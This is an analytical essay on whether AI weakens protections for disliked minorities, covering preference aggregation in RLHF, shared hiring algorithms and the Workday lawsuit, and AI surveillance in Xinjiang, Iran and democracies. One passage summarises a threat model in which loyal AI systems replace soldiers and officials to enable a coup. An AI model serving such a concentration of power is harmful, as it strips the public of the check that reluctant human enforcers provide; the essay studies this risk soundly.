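Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. (Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers.) They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the AI tended to give before training. If the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. If they don't, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. They call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" and conclude that diverse preferences alone do not usually make it fail.

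This is a good reason not to treat the 1/*m* example as typical. But a system can serve people well on average without protecting minorities. As in the earlier examples that added up intensities, even a perfect utilitarian system would restrict A if a hostile faction gained more from the restriction than everyone else lost.

### Training for more than one kind of user

Pluralistic alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems take disagreement between people into account. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the choice of what an AI should do when people disagree from the choice of whose judgements determine whether it has succeeded. The second choice can matter more for a disliked group, because a method that treats all raters fairly may still ignore the people the decision affects.

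Nash learning from human feedback trains the AI without the single score, so that no other way of answering would win more than half of its comparisons with the AI's own. If one answer beats each of the others by a majority, the AI always gives that answer, which in the town hall example means equal treatment. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method also achieves the lowest possible distortion.

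Sometimes no answer beats all the others, because majority preferences form a cycle like the one among packages of bans. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No set of scores can fit these preferences, because 1 would have to score higher than 2, 2 higher than 3, and 3 higher than 1. Nash learning instead has the AI vary its answers. Varying answers may be acceptable in conversation but is hard to defend if the AI decides who may hire a hall.

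Maximin methods divide people into groups and train the AI to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. In the town hall example, suppose tolerant raters give equal treatment a score of 1 and the restriction 0.9, while intolerant raters give equal treatment 0.4 and the restriction 1. The lowest score is 0.4 for equal treatment and 0.9 for the restriction, so the restriction wins, even if only 1% of raters are intolerant. If A's members also count as a group and give the restriction 0, the restriction's lowest score falls to 0 and equal treatment wins. Maximin can therefore protect a target strongly, but only if the developer includes it as one of the groups; otherwise, it gives a small intolerant faction something close to a veto.

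In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared maximin with averaging and other rules, treating countries in an international opinion survey as the groups. They warn that maximin may be too conservative and limit overall performance. They preferred a rule that gives more weight to groups the AI has served badly so far. This rule satisfied the groups more evenly, but it would also give more influence to a hostile faction that kept losing.

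Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method with a similar weakness. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, so a developer can see where raters disagree. The developer can then judge each answer by the bottom of its range. In their experiment with prompts designed to trick an AI, this reduced how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one from 25% to 13%. But the bottom of the range is also very low for an answer that 20% of raters hate, so this cautious approach would probably reject equal treatment for A.

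An AI could also give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that extends Gölz and colleagues' best guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. Each group does well compared with the best single policy for its own members, whereas maximin provides a guarantee only for the worst-off group. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The developer has to know who belongs to which group, and small groups require much more data.

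This works for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. But the town can't give A the hall on the usual terms to suit tolerant users and also on stricter terms to suit intolerant ones. Where users only want information, separate answers would stop a faction from imposing its view on others, though the faction itself might hear only that view.

Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for an AI whose answers reflect each group of raters in proportion to its size, while limiting how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to reduce many people's rankings to a few representative ones. Each representative ranking could guide its own reward model, and the models could then vote as a jury. In the town hall example, four of five representative rankings could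 put equal treatment first and the fifth could put the restriction first, so equal treatment would win 4 to 1.

The table applies these methods to the choice between equal treatment and the restriction, for a faction of 20% and for one of 60%.

| Method | 20% oppose A | 60% oppose A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, six answers | Restriction | Restriction |
| Nash learning | Equal treatment | Restriction |
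| Maximin, A's members not listed | Restriction | Restriction |
| Maximin, A's members listed | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Answers in proportion to raters | Restriction 20% of the time | Restriction 60% of the time |
| Jury of five models | Equal treatment | Restriction |

Nash learning and the jury preserve the protection that A gets from scattered intolerance under a majority vote, but that protection disappears when intolerance is focused. Only maximin with A's members on the list protects A in both cases, and it does so because the developer decided in advance that A's interests count.

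### Principles that developers write

A developer can also decide some questions without asking raters. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, an AI judges answers by written principles, so training doesn't rely only on people's comparisons. A principle such as "do not restrict a group's ordinary liberties because users dislike it" would settle the town hall question whatever share of raters opposed A.

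Current models depend on both pooled ratings and written principles, but the proportion is unclear. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes RLHF as the foundational technique of AI alignment today, but notes that Anthropic's researchers have pushed to replace it with approaches such as Constitutional AI while continuing to explore RLHF. A commercial chatbot's treatment of disliked groups may therefore reflect more than its raters' preferences.

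Ali and colleagues object that written principles bypass human disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that a few people usually make the important decisions about how an AI system works. They argue for public input at every stage, from choosing the training data to setting the objectives. A group that most people dislike might prefer that a few people decide, as long as they are on its side, though Madison warned against counting on that.

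Pooled preferences can still influence an AI trained on good principles, because principles can conflict. For example, one might require equal treatment while another requires the AI to avoid answers that many users find offensive. Halpern and colleagues note that someone must use discretion to resolve such conflicts. If the developer does this by asking raters which answer they prefer, the faction's rankings count again.

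## Hiring software: many employers, one screening system

Many employers buy the software that screens their job applicants from the same few companies. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2023, more than 60 of the hundred largest US companies used a single vendor, HireVue. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Hiring is one of the few fields where researchers have measured its effects. One vendor's records show that more applicants fail every screening than chance would explain, but researchers disagree about whether this leaves more people, or different people, without jobs.

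### Ten decisions or one

Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, about one person is rejected by all ten. If they all rely on one shared decision about each applicant, 500 people are. The average applicant gets five acceptances either way, so an employer that looked only at its own figures would notice no change. Critics of monoculture call the result systemic exclusion, meaning that the same people lose every opportunity of a certain kind.

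Having many separate employers protects applicants differently from how scattered intolerance protects minorities. An employer doesn't need a majority to reject someone, so one prejudiced employer does harm even if nobody shares the prejudice, but the applicant can apply elsewhere. Most employers want good workers, and they may reject someone they don't dislike, either by mistake or because they correctly judge the person unsuitable. Being shut out of work can ruin someone's life, but it isn't repression by law, since the person can still speak, vote and hold meetings.

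### Why employers may share a system that serves them worse

A shared algorithm can hurt employers too, even if it is more accurate than their own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms go in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate as ranked by its own evaluator or by an algorithm available to both. They proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always an algorithm that is somewhat better than the firms' own evaluators and that both firms will choose, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it.

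For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires. (It uses the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by 50% for the evaluators and 54% for the algorithm.)

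| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 1.236, compared with 1.241 when neither does. The firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's runner-up. A separate evaluator might have found a good candidate the first firm overlooked. The loss in this example is small, but it shows why competition alone may not keep employers' judgements independent.

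### Whether shared data fails the same people

Systems don't have to be identical to fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems built from shared parts do so, using this measure:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

If three systems each fail 20% of people independently, all three will fail the same 0.8% of people. If all three fail the same 4% instead, the measure is 5, because that is five times the chance rate. A value of 1 means no more shared failures than chance would produce.

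Training the systems on the same data reliably raised the measure on three algorithmic fairness datasets. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. Adding a simple classifier to an unchanged foundation model produced more shared failures than retraining the whole model. The failures in these experiments were classification errors, not rejections by real employers.

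### One vendor's records

The 2026 study used records from the vendor pymetrics of 4.2 million real applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played short computer games meant to measure traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played like the staff. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

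Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% got no recommendation from the models. Among those who applied for ten, 4% got none. As a rough comparison, if every application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, about 3% of people would be rejected for all four jobs and fewer than 0.02% for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues compared more carefully, using each job's own rejection rate, and still found more people rejected everywhere than chance would explain.

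They then analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the shared vendor caused the excess, though the datasets differ in other ways. For example, the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers instead of a model's recommendations.

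Part of the explanation may be that pymetrics stored the results of the games and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application in that period. Still, the models were far from identical. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people don't apply for every job. In a simulation of more realistic searches, applicants had to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

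The study also found racial gaps that don't appear in the pooled figures. US guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is too large to put down to chance. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of jobs failed the test for Black applicants, and those jobs received 26% of Black applicants' applications. These gaps remained even though pymetrics had tried to remove such bias from each model. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they can't say how many of those rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

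### Who ends up with a job

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that being screened out matters much less than who ends up with a job. (Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be jobless whether or not employers share a ranking. When one firm hires the top candidate, the next firm moves on to the runner-up, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. With separate rankings, someone whom all 90 firms rank second could end up without a job if each firm has a different favourite.

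This is a good answer to the calculation with ten employers, which assumes that accepting more people creates more jobs. But it doesn't apply to civil liberties, because a state can let one more person speak or become a citizen without refusing someone else. A shared system that wrongly denies people these rights does increase the number of people without them.

Even with a fixed number of jobs, it matters who misses out. Hedden and Raghavan argue that sharing one algorithm can either raise or lower the risk to a minority. If every available algorithm ranks one group or another at the bottom, sharing one will shut out the group it ranks last, while using several might not shut out any group. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but several still could by accident. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in a single system.

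They also suggest that one system could combine the judgements of many systems, for example by averaging their scores. In their simulations, the combined system hired slightly better candidates than separate systems did, because averaging cancels random errors. But averaging doesn't cancel prejudices that the systems share. A large study of US employers, cited in the 2022 paper on shared components, found that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of racial bias in interview decisions. Averaging could spread that bias to the other firms.

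Suppose 90 firms each have one job to fill, and the same 100 equally good people apply to all of them. Ten of the applicants belong to group A. Eighteen firms rank A's members last, and the other 72 rank everyone at random.

| How firms rank applicants | Members of A left jobless, out of ten |
|---|---|
| At random, with no prejudice | 1 on average |
| Each firm uses its own ranking | 1 to 3 on average, depending on which firms hire first |
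| All firms use the average of the 90 rankings | About 9 |

When each firm ranks applicants separately, members of A can mostly find work at the 72 firms that don't penalize them. If every firm uses the average ranking instead, those firms' random differences cancel out, but the penalty from the other 18 remains and applies at all 90.

If a different 18 firms were prejudiced against each of five groups of ten, the average ranking would leave about two members of each group jobless, but almost none of the other 50 applicants. The size of the job shortage would limit the harm to each group, but prejudices held by only some firms would still put the groups at a disadvantage at every firm.

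### Mobley v. Workday

A California lawsuit may decide how far a vendor is responsible for such results. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). She let the case continue on the theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools don't make hiring decisions and aren't trained to use race, age or disability.

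Much of the dispute is about whether there is one system. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over bring their age discrimination claims together. She reasoned that Mobley had plausibly alleged a "unified policy", namely Workday's AI recommendation system, even if its effects differed across employers. Workday had objected that employers can turn the AI features off. The complaint also alleges that Workday's screening incorporates pymetrics, but Workday says the feature only connects employers to other companies' tools.

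Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that the judge later kept claims under California law in the case. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July 2026 she refused Workday an early appeal on the age claims. She had also ruled that Workday could keep its own bias-testing data confidential, which may make the effects of its tools harder to prove.

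In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and unanswered applications at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

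If Workday is right about those employers, something other than its AI may explain many of the rejections. A long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself, because someone with a 3% chance of getting each job would be rejected 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, even if every employer decided independently. Comparing similar applicants at employers that did and didn't use the features would provide stronger evidence.

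### Keeping several systems

Some critics want the law to stop any one company's algorithm from dominating a sector of hiring or lending. If employers used different systems, an applicant whom one system misjudged could try an employer that used another.

Having many screening systems protects applicants only if the systems make different mistakes. Vendors often train on overlapping data and use the same information, such as résumés and LinkedIn profiles. (Developers who train language models on the same pool of human ratings could have the same problem.) Suppose ten systems each reject half of all applicants, but all ten have learned from similar data to reject the same 20%. If their decisions about everyone else are independent, about 20% of applicants are rejected by all ten, compared with 0.1% if the systems were fully independent. Adding ten more systems trained on the same data wouldn't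 help that 20%. A regulator would therefore have to check whether systems reject the same people, not just count vendors.

Separate systems may also learn more over time, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the best argument against monoculture. If a shared system starts out underrating some kind of candidate, employers who follow it will rarely hire such people, so it won't get the evidence needed to correct it. In simulations where people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had done better so far, separate groups with their own records identified the better option more often than one group with a shared record. A single system could recommend less familiar candidates to learn how they perform, but an employer may not want to risk hiring one so that other employers can learn from the result.

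The philosopher Kathleen Creel prefers to have each firm add some randomness to its screening. For example, if each of ten employers sent a human recruiter a random 10% of the applications its software rejected, someone rejected by all ten systems would have a 65% chance of reaching at least one recruiter. This works even if all the systems have learned the same prejudice, as long as the recruiters don't share it. But recruiters would also have to read more applications from unsuitable people, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires giving weaker candidates a chance if that reduces the chances of stronger ones.

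## Policing in Xinjiang and beyond: how many enforcers repression needs

Even a faction that controls the government needs people to carry out its orders. If few people are willing to repress a group, that group may be fairly safe even if no vote protects it. AI could weaken this protection by replacing some of the enforcers. The evidence from China is mixed. Police agencies that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers, but Xinjiang advertised record numbers of police jobs as its surveillance grew.

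### What automation can replace

*The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson 2025) argues that automated policing makes authoritarian rule easier because a commander needs fewer officers to control an area. Cameras and drones cost less than patrols, and software can search thousands of hours of footage that nobody has time to watch. Automation also replaces officers who might refuse orders out of shame or tell journalists about them.

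How much labour surveillance software saves depends on the task. Suppose enforcing a ban on group A's meetings takes 100 officers: 40 to watch for meetings, 20 to identify the people there and 40 to break the meetings up. Software that did all the watching and identifying would reduce the number to 40. Better software wouldn't reduce it further, because breaking up a meeting takes physical force. Machines that can use force were still at an early stage in 2025. Tokson describes Chinese police robots that follow a wanted person until officers arrive, and others that knock suspects over or fire a net at them.

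### The smallest faction that can enforce its will

Suppose repression needs a share *e* of the population as enforcers, and a share *p* of the faction is willing and able to serve. A faction that makes up a share *f* of the population supplies *fp* enforcers, so it is large enough only if:

*f* ≥ *e* / *p*

Xinjiang, in north-western China, gives an idea of how large *e* can be. In *Policing East Turkistan*, an explainer for the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project, Carrdus (2023) estimates that the authorities have detained 1.8 million people in Xinjiang since 2016. That is close to one in six of the region's mostly Muslim Uyghurs and other Turkic residents. Carrdus also cites Adrian Zenz and James Leibold's estimate that Xinjiang had 478 police and other security posts per 100,000 people in 2017, compared with 212 in China as a whole.

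So *e* was about 0.48%. If 2% of a faction would serve, which is only an assumption, the faction would have to be at least 24% of the population. If automation halved the number of posts, 12% would be enough. In the earlier society with five factions of 20%, no faction could supply enough enforcers without that automation, but each of the five could with it.

The result is very sensitive to both numbers, as the table shows.

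| Security posts per 100,000 people | Faction needed if 1% of it serves | If 2% serves | If 5% serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 239 (half the Xinjiang estimate) | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| 478 (the Xinjiang estimate) | 48% | 24% | 10% |
| 1,340 (with the People's Armed Police) | Impossible | 67% | 27% |

The last row adds a paramilitary force that the estimate of 478 leaves out. One analysis put its strength in Xinjiang at 200,000 in 2017, or about 860 per 100,000 residents. But some of the 478 posts are for ordinary police work. Subtracting the national average of 212 leaves 266, which lowers the threshold to 13% if 2% of the faction serves.

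A shortage of enforcers protects small minorities least, because repressing them takes fewer people. The Chinese authorities were trying to control roughly 11 million Uyghurs and other Turkic people. Banning the meetings of a few hundred people would take far fewer enforcers.

The model also leaves out unpaid help. In Xinjiang, local volunteers keep watch on groups of about ten households, can search homes almost at will, and record details such as whether people pray. Ordinary government offices also take part, and the Forestry Bureau ran an internment camp for a time. Many of these people may have no particular wish to repress Uyghurs, but they do some of the work that the model assigns to the faction.

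### Hiring enforcers from outside the faction

The model's most serious omission is that a government can pay people who don't share the faction's hatred. If a share *h* of everyone else will serve for money, the condition becomes:

*fp* + (1 − *f*)*h* ≥ *e*

With the Xinjiang estimate and *p* at 2%, a faction of about 10% is enough if 0.3% of other people will work as enforcers. If 0.48% will do so, a faction of any size is enough.

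Xinjiang's government hired Uyghurs to police Uyghurs, so it didn't need to rely on people who hated them. *Chen Quanguo*, a 2017 China Brief article by Zenz and Leibold named after the region's Communist Party leader, reports that lower-level security jobs paid about 4,700 yuan a month, 50% more than the average wage in the region's smaller private businesses. Applicants usually needed only a middle or high school education. In *Securitizing Xinjiang*, Zenz and Leibold (2019) describe the result as co-opting Uyghurs into policing their own people. Carrdus also mentions accounts of Uyghur officers being threatened with internment if they tried to resign.

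Even a dense police force need not be very expensive. If each officer earned 4,700 yuan a month, wages for 478 officers per 100,000 people would cost about 270 yuan per resident a year, less than a tenth of one month's pay in those private businesses. A vigilante group might be unable to raise this much, but a government could through taxes.

The *e*/*p* threshold is therefore a better guide to what a faction can do with volunteers than with a public budget. A minority can't count on a shortage of enforcers to protect it from a faction that controls the budget. Its protection depends on who governs and, since officials can start repression without public demand, on what the law lets them do. Automation still makes repression easier for such a government, because it has fewer people to pay and keep loyal.

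### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government keep control comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They combined three kinds of data on China's prefectures, the level of government below the province:

- 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, from a database of news reports.
- Nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, of which 28,023 were between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.
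- Daily records of 18 kinds of weather measurement, such as rain, thunder and wind speed.

Comparing places with more and less facial recognition would be misleading, because police buy the technology in response to unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest was followed by a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases in the next quarter. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police can't influence. They predicted how much unrest each prefecture would normally have from its weather and from whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology:

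unrest = *β*₁ × AI stock + *β*₂ × weather + *β*₃ × weather × AI stock + prefecture effect + quarter effect + error

"AI stock" is the AI that the police had bought up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the unrest predicted from the weather. The estimate of *β*₂ was 0.92, so unrest did rise when the weather predicted it. The estimate of *β*₃ was −0.23, so each extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the weather's effect by about 25%. AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no difference. This suggests that the ability to identify people, not just film them, deterred or prevented some unrest.

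Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect better-run prefectures buying more technology and having less unrest. The result also barely changed when Beraja and colleagues accounted for earlier police hiring. However, the main estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. The study also counted unrest of all kinds, so it shows that AI helped the authorities keep order, but not how much it helped them restrict a disliked minority.

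Police hiring was significantly lower a year after an agency bought the technology, which in the model means that *e* fell. A larger share of new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol, as one would expect if cameras replaced some patrols but people still had to analyse the results.

### Why surveillance and police numbers can grow together

In Xinjiang, *e* rose while surveillance expanded. *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* (Zenz and Leibold, 2017) reports that the region first advertised jobs monitoring video surveillance in 2014 and added jobs monitoring the internet in 2015. In 2016 it advertised 31,687 security jobs, more than three times as many as in 2015. China Brief reports that it advertised 90,866 in the twelve months to July 2017. About 95% of these were for assistant police, who would mostly work at some 7,500 new street-corner police stations. But in a sample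 of recruitment rounds for assistant police from 2016 and 2017, the authorities filled about 70% of the places.

The number of enforcers depends on how many cases they handle as well as on how long each case takes:

enforcers needed = number of cases × officer time per case

If AI halves the time police spend on each case but uncovers three times as many cases, they need 50% more officers. Something like this may have happened in Xinjiang. A database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects information from cameras, phones, electricity meters and parcel deliveries, and flags people for police to investigate. Officers then have to find and question those people. Police and neighbourhood staff also enter much of the information by hand.

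These figures don't necessarily contradict Beraja and colleagues. Their hiring data average 59 police recruits per prefecture a year, or about 20,000 across all 344 prefectures. Xinjiang alone advertised more than four times that many police jobs in one year, so their data probably leave out most assistant police. Facial recognition may have replaced some regular officers even as the authorities hired many cheaper staff. Their main analysis also excludes contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang.

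The two results may also reflect different aims. A police force that wants to keep the control it has can use AI to save labour, but one that wants to check on millions of people every day may use the labour it saves to check on them more often. Automation is therefore more likely to reduce *e* for a limited restriction, such as a ban on meetings, than for an attempt to control a whole people's daily life.

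Xinjiang's figures are also almost ten years old, and the technology was less advanced than its reputation. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, report that simple rules, not machine learning, determined detentions under the platform. The labour the region needed in 2017 is therefore a poor guide to how much a government would need with much more capable AI.

### False alarms, evasion and bad data

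In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI is much better at recognising someone the police already suspect than at finding unknown opponents in a large population. Suppose 100 people in a population of one million are planning a protest, and software classifies 99% of people correctly. It flags 99 of the planners but also about 10,000 other people, so 99% of the alerts are false. Police who follow up every alert waste time and anger innocent people. If they raise the threshold for an alert, they miss more planners.

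People also change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for. They wear masks, leave their phones at home or use coded language, so a model trained on last month's data becomes less useful. During China's 2022 protests against Covid restrictions, people held up blank sheets of paper, so there were no forbidden words to detect.

Officials can corrupt the system from inside. They may hide unrest when their superiors demand stability, or exaggerate it when they demand vigilance. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Anastasopoulos and Lian think such abuses added to the anger behind the later protests, after which the government abruptly relaxed its Covid rules.

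Their most striking example is Iran, which had installed AI cameras to catch women breaking its dress code. In January 2026, millions of people across all 31 provinces joined the country's largest protests since 1979. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. By September the police had arrested 6,000 people over the protests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026). *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026) cites a rights group's count of at least 121 death sentences.

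Iran's experience shows that a government with AI cameras can still face a mass uprising. It is weaker evidence of what AI could do at its best, because those cameras were meant to detect uncovered hair, not to predict protests.

### Which limits more capable AI would ease

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't remove these limits. They are right that some errors will always remain, but a government doesn't need perfect predictions to repress people, and more capable AI could greatly ease several of these limits.

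False alarms are the clearest case. When threats are rare, software with any given error rate produces many false alarms, but the error rate can fall. The table uses the same population, with 100 people planning a protest, and assumes that the software always finds 99 of them.

| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
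| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

More capable AI could also investigate the alerts itself. If this second check wrongly confirmed only 1% of the roughly 10,000 false alarms, about 100 would remain. The second check would need different evidence from the first, or it would repeat the same mistakes. No system can detect a plan before someone makes it, which matters when people join a protest on impulse.

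More capable AI would probably also make evasion harder, since it could interpret coded language and adapt to new habits more quickly than today's systems. It still couldn't analyze a conversation that left no record. But a group that can meet only in secret has already lost much of its freedom to meet, so evasion protects it only partly.

Bad data would be harder to fix. AI could compare local officials' reports with camera footage and phone records, making unrest harder to hide, but it couldn't easily tell who was loyal if most people were faking loyalty. Greater accuracy wouldn't have helped the bank customers in Henan, because officials told the system to block them. More capable software would have blocked them just as effectively, unless its developer had built it to refuse.

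All these limits protect hidden opponents better than a visible minority. A government that wants to restrict people because of their religion or language often knows who they are, or can find out from existing records. If it is willing to punish the whole group, it may not mind false alarms either. Sania and colleagues report that the platform in Xinjiang treated mosque donations as worth recording and used arbitrary signs of criminality, such as changes in facial expression. Such signs were good enough for mass detention, though they would be a poor way to find terrorists.

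The political damage from false alarms also depends on who suffers them. China's Covid restrictions affected people of every kind, and protests broke out in many cities. If the errors fall almost entirely on a group that others dislike or ignore, public anger may be too weak to restrain the government. Scattered intolerance might not protect the group, because people who have no quarrel with it don't necessarily protest when the police harass it.

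### When enforcers refuse

Better software would do least to replace armed force, which Iran used when surveillance had failed to prevent the protests. Governments still need people to use that force, and people sometimes refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly building. Staff and politicians blocked the doors, and the soldiers didn't fire on them. Tokson describes how an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed of himself, and the soldier backed down.

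Refusal isn't a dependable safeguard, as the killings in Iran show. The foreign militias may have been useful to the regime because they had weaker ties to the protesters. A government can also choose its most loyal units or pay its forces well. But it can't be sure how many of them will obey, and this uncertainty may deter it from giving some orders.

Replacing many people with one AI system would change the odds that an order is carried out. Suppose an order needs at least 60 of 100 soldiers to obey, and each decides independently with a 50% chance of obeying. The order succeeds about 3% of the time. If copies of a single AI system replace the soldiers, and there is a 50% chance that its developer built it to obey such orders, the order succeeds 50% of the time. Real soldiers influence one another, so their decisions aren't fully independent, but they are more independent than the decisions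 of identical machines. A shared hiring system creates the same problem, because it removes the chance that somebody else will decide differently.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and workers, but that AI far more capable than the systems of that time could replace all of them with systems loyal to one person. The report also points out that AI needn't be obedient. It recommends building systems that follow the law, buying military AI from several suppliers, and ensuring that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than soldiers, who might obey them.

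This safeguard would protect against a coup but not against a lawful ban on a minority's meetings. A human officer who thinks such a ban unjust can arrive late, issue a warning or put other work first. A system that always follows the law would enforce the ban every time. To keep the protection that minorities get from reluctant officers, a legislature would have to write it into law, for example by letting only human officers enforce some laws.

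### Automated surveillance in democracies

Democracies already use many of the same tools. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems in different countries, mostly using sources they examined in July and August 2025. In the United States, cameras from the company Flock Safety read licence plates in more than 6,000 cities. In Britain, 13 local police forces used vans that scan faces in the street, and no specific law regulated them. Tokson reports that police in Chicago and New York had linked thousands or tens of thousands of cameras into AI-assisted networks, and that about a dozen US police departments had bought the same model of patrol robot as New York.

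None of this shows that these governments are repressing minorities. Sania and colleagues chose their six cases to find features that can help authoritarian practices, and they left the study of safeguards that might prevent those practices to later research, so their study can't show how often such systems lead to repression in a democracy. In Moscow, by contrast, a face-scanning payment system for the metro had helped police detain 141 people by 2022 for taking part in protests. Police also arrested some former protesters before public holidays, when no new protest had begun.

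Local control may limit such abuses less than expected. Flock's customers include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police, and each owns the data it collects. But informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state laws that restrict the use of licence-plate data. Officers must record why they search the data, but investigations found that their reasons were often too vague to audit. A city could therefore end up aiding a federal crackdown through its cameras, even if it would never send its own officers to help.

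Surveillance may also let officials target a minority without a law against it. Tokson points out that constant monitoring could give US police grounds to arrest almost anyone for a minor offence, such as speeding or jaywalking. If all 1,000 residents of a district sometimes jaywalk, a police chief could arrest only the 50 who belong to group A. The group's enemies would then need only influence over the chief, rather than a majority for a ban or many officers.

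Tokson proposes that courts or legislatures limit AI searches of camera footage to serious crimes that somebody has already reported, and stop AI systems from generating crime reports. This would prevent the police chief from using software to collect minor offences and choose among the offenders. Tokson also suggests civilian boards could decide which crimes AI may police, though a board elected by people who dislike group A might not protect that group.

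Independent testing can sometimes stop a harmful system. Amsterdam developed an AI system to detect welfare fraud. In tests before the pilot, its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who weren't Dutch citizens. The city abandoned it after a series of bias audits. It was the only one of the six systems officials are known to have formally dismantled, and one of two whose developers had allowed outside evaluators to test it.

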